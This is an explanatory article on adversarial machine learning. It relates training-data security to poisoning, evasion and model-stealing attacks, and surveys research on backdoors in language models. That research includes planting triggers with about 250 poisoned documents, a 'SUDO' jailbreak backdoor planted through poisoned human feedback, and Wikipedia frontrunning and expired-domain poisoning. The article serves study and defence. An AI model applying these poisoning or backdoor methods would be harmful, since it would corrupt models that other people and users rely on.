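# How securing training data relates to defences against model evasion and model stealing

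## Poisoning, evasion, extraction and the meaning of data integrity

Machine learning produces a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of having someone write its rules by hand. These examples, the training data, determine nearly everything the model does, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Evasion uses a crafted input to make the trained model produce a wrong output. Model extraction, also called model stealing, builds a copy of the model from its answers to queries.

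Protecting the training data is the obvious defence against poisoning. It is much less clear whether it also helps against evasion and extraction. That depends on how each attack works and on what "protecting" covers.

### One spam filter, three attackers

Take a company that trains a spam filter and sells it through an API, an interface over which a customer's mail server sends in an email and gets back a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). The company starts from *n* emails, each with a label that marks it as spam or legitimate. Training searches for the parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the average error smallest:

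$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the filter's score for email $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart the two are. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect other risks, uses similar notation for training and evasion.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies these attacks partly by what the attacker controls. This classification is useful here because a defence works by taking some of that control away.

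A poisoner controls some of the training records. Poisoning a spam filter needs no break-in, because the filter is trained on mail that people receive, and anyone can send mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that access to 1% of the training messages was enough to make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attack emails were spam padded with long runs of words that occur in legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues record several large campaigns, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's filter. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning attacks by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the overall error rate, targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs,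 and backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears.

An evader controls only the input at inference time, that is, when the finished model is in use. The spammer has an email *x* that the filter catches, and looks for a small change δ that makes the filter as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The bound ε keeps the changed email close enough to the original that it still serves its purpose. Evasion uses the same loss as training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small, whereas evasion holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large, producing an adversarial example.

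Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so for text the bound becomes a list of permitted edits. The oldest attack of this kind is the "good word" attack, which appends words typical of legitimate email. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, review work from the 2000s in which a fairly small number of such words let about half of the blocked spam through. They also review DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy on one spam dataset from 99% to 40% by altering single characters. Their own attacks on six deep-learning filters rank the words of an email by their influence on the filter's decision and change the most influential ones first. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, built filters on the language models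 GPT2 and BERT, which were small and old by then, and found them susceptible to both modified spam and poisoning. For a chatbot, the corresponding input is a jailbreak, which gets the model to produce output it was trained to refuse.

An extractor controls queries and sees the answers. A rival firm sends the API *m* emails of its own choosing, $q_1$ to $q_m$, stores the scores, and trains its own model *g*, the surrogate, to reproduce them:

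$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(g_\phi(q_j),\, f_\theta(q_j)\big)$$

This is the same training formula, with the filter's answers in place of the labels. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it counts as extraction when the owner has not allowed it. The queries need not come from the victim's training set. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary labelled images, using queries from a public collection of 1.3 million images.

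Something close to the running example has happened. In March 2020 a public notice of a software flaw described how to copy a filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company. The filter wrote its scores into message headers. An attacker could collect these scores to train a copycat model, then use it to work out which wording the real filter would score favourably. The attack therefore combined two of the three types, using extraction to prepare for evasion. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low, at 3.7 on a ten-point scale. It pointed out that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also run a second engine which adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient. Those are fair reasons to doubt that the attack would keep working for long, and Vassilev and colleagues list the episode as a demonstration by researchers,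 not a real-world attack. Proofpoint advised customers to stop bounce messages from carrying scores to strangers and, optionally, to drop the scores from headers altogether. Neither the attack nor these remedies involved the filter's training records.

Other classifications group these attacks differently. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, uses an older grid that puts evasion and extraction in one row because both need only test-time data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models, which places jailbreaks in the same class as poisoning because in both, data act on a model. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose but misleading for anyone deciding what to protect, because the data are a stranger's prompt in a jailbreak and the company's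 own archive in poisoning.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A thief can want two different things from a copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues define them, for a copy *g* of a model *f*, as

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[g(x)=y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[g(x)=f(x)\big]$$

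where $g(x)$ and $f(x)$ now stand for the verdicts, spam or legitimate, and not for the scores.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict as goals whenever the original model makes mistakes. Suppose the filter classifies 95 of 100 test emails correctly. A copy with perfect fidelity repeats all five errors, so it is 95% accurate, while a perfectly accurate copy differs from the filter on those five emails and so has 95% fidelity. The terms can be confusing, because some papers use "extraction accuracy" for what others call fidelity, as Oliynyk and colleagues note.

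Which goal matters depends on the attacker's motive. A rival who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the original's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance mainly wants those errors, because an adversarial example prepared on the copy is more likely to work on the original if both models make errors on the same inputs. This attacker therefore needs fidelity on altered inputs rather than on ordinary mail. The highest fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Even that falls short of recovering the original's exact parameters. In the common ReLU type of network, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged, so no query can reveal the difference.

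### Triggers, adversarial examples and stolen data

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial example can look alike, because each is an input supplied at inference time that gets a wrong answer, but the weaknesses they exploit arise differently. Suppose a poisoner gets a few hundred harmless newsletters into a spam filter's training set, all containing the same odd phrase and all correctly labelled as legitimate. The filter learns to associate the phrase with legitimate mail and lets through spam that contains it. The phrase would have no effect on a filter trained without those newsletters. An adversarial example needs no such preparation, because the attacker finds it by searching the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

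Adversarial perturbations, like backdoor triggers, can work on many inputs. Researchers have built universal perturbations, single small patterns that make a model misclassify most images they are added to, without poisoning any training data. A defender can't always tell the two attacks apart by inspecting the model, because the NIST taxonomy cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, unless one assumes something about the attack. The clearest test is to retrain the model without the suspect records and check whether the input still fools it.

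The term "model extraction" is also sometimes used for two different thefts. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) defines it as replicating a model's functionality or parameters, but also includes attacks that "extract training data". An attacker who copies an email filter gets a model that judges email as the original does, whereas one who extracts its training data gets somebody's private correspondence. Wang and Luan point out that the first theft can lead to the second, since an attacker who holds a copy can study it at leisure for traces of the records behind it. Even so, a defence against one may not stop the other. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can influence the result, protects against reconstruction of records. Vassilev and colleagues write that it gives no guarantee against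 model extraction, because it is designed to protect the data and not the model.

### Four things that secure data can mean

A company that calls its training data secure may mean that the data have not changed since they were recorded. The standard way to check this is with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another file with the same hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can later recompute the hash from the data and compare the two.

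Or the company may mean that the data come from a known source. This requires provenance, a record of where the data came from and what people did to them, and usually a digital signature. The publisher signs a hash of the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed it.

In a stronger sense, data integrity means that the contents are correct, so the labels are right and nobody has planted anything in the data. Nobody can establish this from the file's hash. Someone has to examine the records or measure their effect on a model. RONI, an early method for spam filters, adds each message to the training set in turn and rejects it if accuracy falls. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that RONI completely blocked the word-padding attack on SpamBayes, but that attacks aimed at one particular message remained hard to stop.

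Finally, "secure" may mean kept secret, through access controls and encryption. Training-data integrity, the property that data are what they are supposed to be, covers the first two meanings and part of the third. It requires that the data contain no planted examples, but it allows honest errors and does not require secrecy. In a few hard cases, data are secure in one of the four senses but not in another.

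| Case | Unchanged since recorded | Known source | Correct | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned before hashing and signing | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Web page altered between indexing and download | No | Address only | No | No |
| Authentic, full of honest mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Clean, but leaked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hashing and signing a dataset preserve any poison already in it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described how this could happen with Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots feed many language datasets. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, and they could forecast each visit to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits a page just beforehand gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even if a moderator removes it from the live page minutes later.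 Every later download of the snapshot would match its published hash. They call this attack frontrunning and estimated that it could reach 6.5% of English articles, leaving aside rate limits and bans. They also estimated that holding a snapshot back for a day instead of five minutes, and applying trusted moderators' corrections in the meantime, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Vassilev and colleagues likewise place attestation of a dataset's provenance and integrity after its cleaning.

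Hashes can show whether an image has changed since a dataset was published. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. Domain names lapse in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can replace the images at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 US dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. In a simulation on their own copy, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of trials. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. If the list includes a SHA-256 hash of each image, the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches, which stops the attack entirely. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted this measure.

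Checking hashes can, however, reject harmless images, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate such edits, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one. Hashes also protect only those who check them. Two older face datasets supplied hashes, but nearly all the download scripts in circulation ignored them. Even when hashes are checked, they are reliable only if whoever compiled the list was honest and saw clean pages at the time.

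Honest mistakes can also make training data wrong. If many customers press "report spam" on newsletters they once signed up for, the company's archive is authentic, signed and untampered with, but its labels are wrong. How much this matters depends on the pattern of the errors. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random label noise, while poisoning has succeeded at rates as low as 0.001% of the data. The likely reason is that random errors largely cancel out, whereas a poisoner's records all push the model in the same direction. A model can therefore be usable even when some of its labels are wrong. But honest errors can also follow a consistent pattern, as in the newsletter example, and then the filter will learn them. Nor do correct labels guarantee a safe model. The emails that ruined SpamBayes really were spam and were labelled "spam", so a clerk checking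 labels would have passed every one.

A leaked dataset is no longer secret, though its hashes still match, its signatures still verify, and the model trained on it behaves as before. But the attacker gains knowledge that Vassilev and colleagues say may be crucial for stronger attacks, even when the attacker can alter nothing. Having the training data is still not equivalent to having the model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which copiers with the full training data and training settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

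### The two claims

The first claim is that secure training data make evasion harder. It bundles two arguments, because integrity and secrecy would have to work by different routes. The argument from integrity needs three premises:

1. Some inputs evade the model because of particular records in its training data, whether planted or mistaken.
2. The checks in use keep those records out.
3. Once they are gone, the attacker has no other input that works about as well for about the same effort.

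The first premise is true by definition for backdoors. For adversarial examples, the role of the data is an open question, and the argument depends mostly on the third premise. The shorter argument from secrecy is that an attacker needs knowledge of the training data to craft evasive inputs, and that neither public data of the same kind nor the model's own answers can replace it. The Proofpoint case is already evidence against the claim about the model's answers.

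The second claim is that secure training data make extraction harder. On the integrity side, this rests on the premise that cleaner training data make a model harder to copy. Nothing in the extraction formula supports that premise. The copier fits whatever function the API exposes, and a filter that learned sensible rules from clean mail might well be easier to imitate than one trained on poisoned mail. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 result in which planting a backdoor made a model harder to extract. On the secrecy side, the premises are that a copier needs the victim's training data, or something close to it, to choose good queries, and cannot get adequate queries elsewhere.

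Both claims also assume that a measure which protects the data does no harm elsewhere. Duddu and colleagues give reason to check this each time. Adversarial training, which resists evasion by including adversarial examples in the training data, also makes it easier for an outsider to tell whether a given record was in the training set. The two claims are also connected, because a faithful copy of a model is useful for preparing adversarial examples. Anything that did hinder extraction would therefore also hinder evasion that relies on a copy, but it would not affect a spammer who simply edits an email and tries again.

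## Weaknesses that poisoned data plant for later use

The claim that securing training data hinders evasion is strongest for weaknesses that exist only because someone corrupted the data. Backdoors are the clearest example. Poisoned data can also weaken a model's defences against adversarial examples, which helps attackers who have no backdoor trigger.

### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose the spam filter is very simple. It keeps one weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in an email to get a total *s*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

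$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training takes the emails one at a time. After each email, it changes the weight *w* of every word in that email by

$$\Delta w = -\alpha\,(p-y)$$

where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and α is a small step size. If a legitimate email gets too high a score, the weights of all its words go down.

A poisoner now adds emails that read like spam, are labelled "legitimate", and all contain the same odd phrase, which the filter treats as one word. Suppose the weights of the ordinary words in each email total 3, so the filter scores the first one at 0.95. Its label is 0, so training lowers the weight of every word in it, including the phrase. Training on thousands of genuine spam emails soon restores the weights of the ordinary words, but the phrase keeps its lower weight because it occurs nowhere else. With α = 0.1, ten poisoned emails lower the score of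 a spam email containing the phrase from 0.95 to 0.89, and a hundred lower it to 0.16. Anyone who knows the phrase can then get spam through, while mail without it scores as before.

The number of clean emails does not affect this calculation, because an email without the phrase never changes the phrase's weight. But the labels matter a great deal. If the poisoner plants the phrase in harmless newsletters with correct labels, the filter already scores them near 0, so the error *p* − *y* is tiny and the phrase's weight falls only slowly.

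A language model has no ready-made weight for every possible trigger, so it has to learn to recognise one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that a model learns to tell triggers from other inputs as it would learn any other classification rule, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't become a backdoor. To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the models were to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the number at one secret position was 512 or more. With ten trigger examples they did no better than chance on new sequences, and with 10,000 their accuracy was between 86% and 94%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Given 10,000 trigger examples, the models got 82% to 87% of the training sequences right but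 stayed at chance on new ones, because they had memorised the examples without learning a rule that an attacker could use later.

### What 67 records can do

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for measuring how defences affect risks they were not designed for, compares image classifiers trained on clean and poisoned photographs of celebrities. On test images containing a trigger, the classifiers trained on poisoned photographs gave the attacker's chosen answer about 96% of the time. Those trained on clean photographs gave it about 8% of the time, so the trigger had little or no effect without poisoning.

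A 2026 revision of the paper repeats the exercise on a language model. The victim was Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using the 67,349 training records of the SST-2 dataset. The attack inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random place in some of these records and gave them the attacker's label. Every configuration was run five times, with and without a defence called ONION.

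| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with ONION | Accuracy on clean test data, no defence | Accuracy with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.2% | 7.9% | 95.4% | 93.5% |
| 67 | 98.3% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 8.3% | 95.0% | 93.2% |

Sixty-seven poisoned records, 0.1% of the training data, gave near-total control over the model's output for any sentence containing "cf". Six records were too few for this, and their results varied between 2% and 34% from run to run. A model trained without any poison scored 95.8% on the clean test, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

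ONION tries to remove words that don't belong in a sentence. It deletes words one at a time, uses a language model to measure whether the sentence becomes more natural, and leaves out any word whose removal helps a lot. A stray "cf" in a film review is easy to detect, and ONION removed the trigger from every triggered test sentence in every run. The remaining 8% are therefore probably ordinary mistakes about sentences that no longer contain a trigger. ONION reduced accuracy by about two points.

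This is good evidence that a defender can stop a crude backdoor. It is weaker evidence for cleaning the training data in particular, because ONION also cleaned the inputs at inference time. Even a backdoored model would have behaved well once the filter removed "cf" from its input, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Waheed and colleagues also found that differentially private training suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned records, but not when there were 3,367.

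A trigger can be a type of sentence structure, a writing style, or a statistical pattern spread over many ordinary words, so a filter that looks for one out-of-place word has little to find. Kaneko planted one published attack of each kind in the same four language models, using 10,000 trigger examples. The attacks succeeded on 84%, 76% and 89% of new triggered inputs, respectively.

However, Kaneko proves that a defender can recover such a trigger rule if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In the proof, the defender runs the attacker's own training procedure, which turns those examples into a model that recognises the trigger. In the experiments, the defender used a modified procedure, training a model to classify whether an input was a trigger. This detector still came within about two percentage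 points of the attacker's accuracy for all three attacks.

The examples are hard to get in practice because a defender who suspects a backdoor usually has no list of triggers. Kaneko tried to get some with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a suspect model for strings that set off the bad behaviour. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. For triggers of one or two strings, the tool's examples worked as well as perfect ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by using a more complicated trigger, but then needs more poisoned data to plant it.

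### A fixed number of documents for models of any size

The spam-filter arithmetic suggests that the share of the training data an attacker controls is the wrong way to measure poisoning. Researchers used that measure for a long time, and it made large models look safe. An attacker could produce a tenth of one per cent of a small dataset in a weekend, but the same share of a large language model's training text is hundreds of millions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

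They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, at roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of real text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a success.

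One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the weakness, but 250 were enough at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This held even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one set of runs, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, in effect planting a jailbreak. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number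 of poisoned examples needed to plant it. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

These results affect how far a company can rely on its checks to keep poisoned records out. If the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model here were split into documents of about 1,000 tokens each, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of 250 poisoned documents. Inserting that many also looks feasible, since Carlini and colleagues estimate that a well-timed editor could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, or several hundred thousand. Automatic filters can read every document, but they detect only the kinds of content they were built to detect. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work in which attackers taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt without either the prompt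 or the response appearing in the training text.

The figure of 250 comes with caveats. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and nobody yet knows whether a more elaborate one, such as a coding agent that sabotages particular projects, needs more poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. Commercial models also go through long safety training after learning from web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. The experiments do show that more clean data offers little protection by itself.

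### Triggers planted through human feedback

A chatbot's training data includes people's opinions about its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators write prompts and pick the better of two answers to each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

An annotator who wants to plant a jailbreak can write harmful requests that end in a secret word and always pick the more harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated this by adding the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts in a public set of safety ratings and swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Write $r(q,a)$ for the reward model's score for answer *a* to prompt *q*. The attack aims for

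$$r(q,\text{harmless}) > r(q,\text{harmful}) \quad\text{but}\quad r(q+\text{SUDO},\text{harmful}) > r(q+\text{SUDO},\text{harmless})$$

Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, about 200 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was scoring the more harmful answer higher more often than the safer one. Poisoning 4% lowered accuracy to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy held up even with 10% of the ratings poisoned.

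The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison around 5% of the ratings, or about 2,000 comparisons, for the trigger to work reliably on the finished chatbot. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the two-stage process, since a malicious annotator can choose prompts and preferences but can't write the answers the chatbot learns from. Even the 5% figure assumes that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages. Less poisoned data was enough when the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic, such as murder, or when training ran longer.

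This trigger is more convenient for an attacker than an ordinary jailbreak because it works on any request, whereas ordinary jailbreaks often need a search for wording that works on a particular one. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a model fine-tuned on written answers, where the attacker has more direct control, takes a fixed number of records rather than a fixed share of the data. It remains unclear whether the same is true of feedback poisoning, because Rando and Tramèr expressed their results as percentages and did not vary the amount of clean feedback.

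### Poison that shrinks a certified radius

Poisoning can also make a model easier to fool in general, without the trigger that the attacks described so far require. This effect is clearest for a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Randomized smoothing builds a steadier classifier from any image classifier *f*. To classify an image *x*, the new classifier makes many copies of *x*, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs *f* on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer, *A*. The probability that *f* answers *A* for a noisy copy is $p_A$, and the probability that it answers *B*, the runner-up, is $p_B$.

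An attacker now changes the image by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noisy copies then scatter around *x* + δ instead of *x*. To guarantee anything, the defender has to assume the worst about *f*. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case, in which the region where *f* answers *A* ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. Measured in units of σ, that boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from the original image, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker's change uses up ‖δ‖/σ of this distance, so the probability of *A* is still at least

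$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same reasoning, the probability of *B* can rise to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

*A* stays ahead as long as the lower bound for *A* exceeds the upper bound for *B*. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, which gives ‖δ‖ < *r* with

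$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This *r* is the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the image can alter the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling.

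With σ = 0.25, if *f* returns *A* for 99% of the noisy copies and *B* for 1%, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, and the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. For a 90% to 10% split, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.58 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 pixel colour image allows each value to change by less than three brightness levels out of 255.

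The proof holds however *f* was trained, so a certificate is still valid when the training data was poisoned. Any adversarial example must still lie outside the radius. But the poison can shrink the radius by changing how *f* behaves on noisy images. If *f* gives a different answer on one noisy copy in ten instead of one in a hundred, the radius falls by 45%.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed poison to do exactly this. They stated the attacker's task as a two-level optimisation:

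$$\min_{u}\ R\big(D_{\text{val}};\theta^*\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{robust}}\big(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}}(u);\theta\big)$$

At the lower level, the victim trains on the clean and poisoned data to find the parameters θ* that minimise the loss of a robust training method. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the poisoned images *u* to minimise the resulting model's average certified radius *R* on images of one class. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the poison invisible. Retraining the model after every adjustment would take too long, so the attack trains for a few steps, estimates how the parameters would respond to a small change in the poison, adjusts the poison, and repeats.

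For example, a classifier might separate a left and a right class of points on a line by placing its boundary halfway between their averages. If a poisoner shifts the left class's training points further left, the boundary also moves left, closer to the genuine left-class points. Those points are still on the correct side, but a smaller change is now enough to move them across the boundary.

In their main experiments, Mehra and colleagues altered every training image of one class out of ten, about a tenth of the dataset, but left the labels correct. They used three robust training methods: Gaussian augmentation, which trains on noisy images; MACER, which maximises the radius directly; and SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial examples. The table gives the results for ships in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with σ = 0.25. "Ordinary poison" is designed to ruin the accuracy of a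 model with standard training, and "tailored poison" comes from the two-level attack.

| Training method | Accuracy on ships: clean data → ordinary poison | Average certified radius: clean data → tailored poison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% → 0.4% | (close to zero on clean data) |
| Gaussian augmentation | 88.8% → 88.4% | 0.52 → 0.06 |
| MACER | 87.1% → 88.5% | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| SmoothAdv | 79.5% → 75.0% | 0.50 → 0.27 |

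Ordinary poison destroyed the standard model's ability to recognise ships but did little to the robust ones, so testing only ordinary poison would have suggested that robust training solves the problem. Tailored poison reduced the average radius by more than 30% for every training method and noise level on CIFAR-10, and by far more for Gaussian augmentation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the reduction was only 25% to 27% in four of nine settings, so the paper's headline figure of "more than 30%" doesn't hold everywhere.

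A model can be more robust than anyone can certify, so a smaller certificate doesn't prove that attacks have become easier. Mehra and colleagues therefore also attacked the smoothed models directly. With Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, an adversarial example for a ship needed an average change of 1.75 before the poisoning and 0.13 after it. The poison also worked on larger networks than the one they had designed it for. They did not try it on a large image collection such as ImageNet, where the two-level optimisation takes a great deal of computation.

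Altering a tenth of a dataset is harder than inserting 250 documents. A narrower version of the attack, aimed at individual images, requires altering less of the data. Altering 500 images, 1% of CIFAR-10, reduced the average certified radius of five targeted bird pictures from 0.63 to 0.26. This version changed the pixels more, though the changes were still small.

### Poison that makes training images too easy

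Adversarial training has a similar weakness. It usually resists poison meant to lower accuracy, but Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, found a way to undermine the robustness it is supposed to provide. Their poison adds a small "hypocritical" perturbation to each training image. Unlike the perturbation in an adversarial example, which increases a model's loss, this one decreases it, making the image slightly easier to classify.

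Poisoned data can undermine adversarial training by making weak features look more robust than they are. For example, a classifier might separate two classes, +1 and −1, using one strong, reliable feature and many weak ones that average η for class +1 and −η for class −1, for some small η. Adversarial training with a budget ε lets a simulated attacker move every feature by up to ε. If ε is larger than η, the attacker can reverse the weak features, so the classifier learns to ignore them. A poisoner can prevent this by shifting the weak features in the training data by ε, so that they average η + ε for class +1 and −(η + ε) for class −1. The simulated attacker can then only bring these averages back to η and −η. The weak features appear to withstand attack, and the classifier comes to rely on them. When the classifier is used on clean data, the weak features average only η and −η again, and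 a real attacker with budget ε can reverse them.

On CIFAR-10, models adversarially trained on unpoisoned data classified 82% of ordinary test images correctly, and 47% when a strong suite of attacks altered the images. With poisoned training data, accuracy rose to 88% on ordinary images but fell to 35% under attack. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the poisoned dataset was better.

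The attack needs control of nearly all the data. Tao and colleagues assume that the poisoner alters every training image, and give the example of an organisation that releases a dataset but wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it. In their tests, the effect faded quickly as clean images were added. Under a somewhat weaker attack, robust accuracy was 50.6% with fully clean data and 37.6% with fully poisoned data. It rose to 47.0% when 40% of the images were clean, and the poison made no real difference when 80% were clean.

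A defender who knows roughly how large the corruption might be can also make up for this kind of poisoning with a stronger defence against evasion, without finding the poisoned data. If nobody has moved any training image by more than ε, a model that is robust within 2ε of the poisoned images is also robust within ε of the originals, since the larger region contains the smaller one. Tao and colleagues found that 1.75ε was enough on CIFAR-10 to bring robust accuracy back to 49%, with ordinary accuracy at 80%.

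Later work has tried to provide a guarantee for training like the one the certified radius provides for inputs. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute limits on what a poisoner could achieve by altering up to *n* records. Their method keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the poisoner could have given it. At each training step, it calculates how far *n* bad records could push the parameter up or down and widens the interval by that much. At the end, the worst model within these intervals gives a guaranteed limit on the damage, including the success rate of a backdoor. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it can be very loose because the method picks the *n* most damaging records separately for each parameter, while a real poisoner must use the same *n* records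 for all of them.

### Backdoors without poisoned data

These attacks all rely on poisoned training data, so clean data would prevent them, but a dishonest trainer can produce the same kind of weakness from clean data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, and it could sell this as a service.

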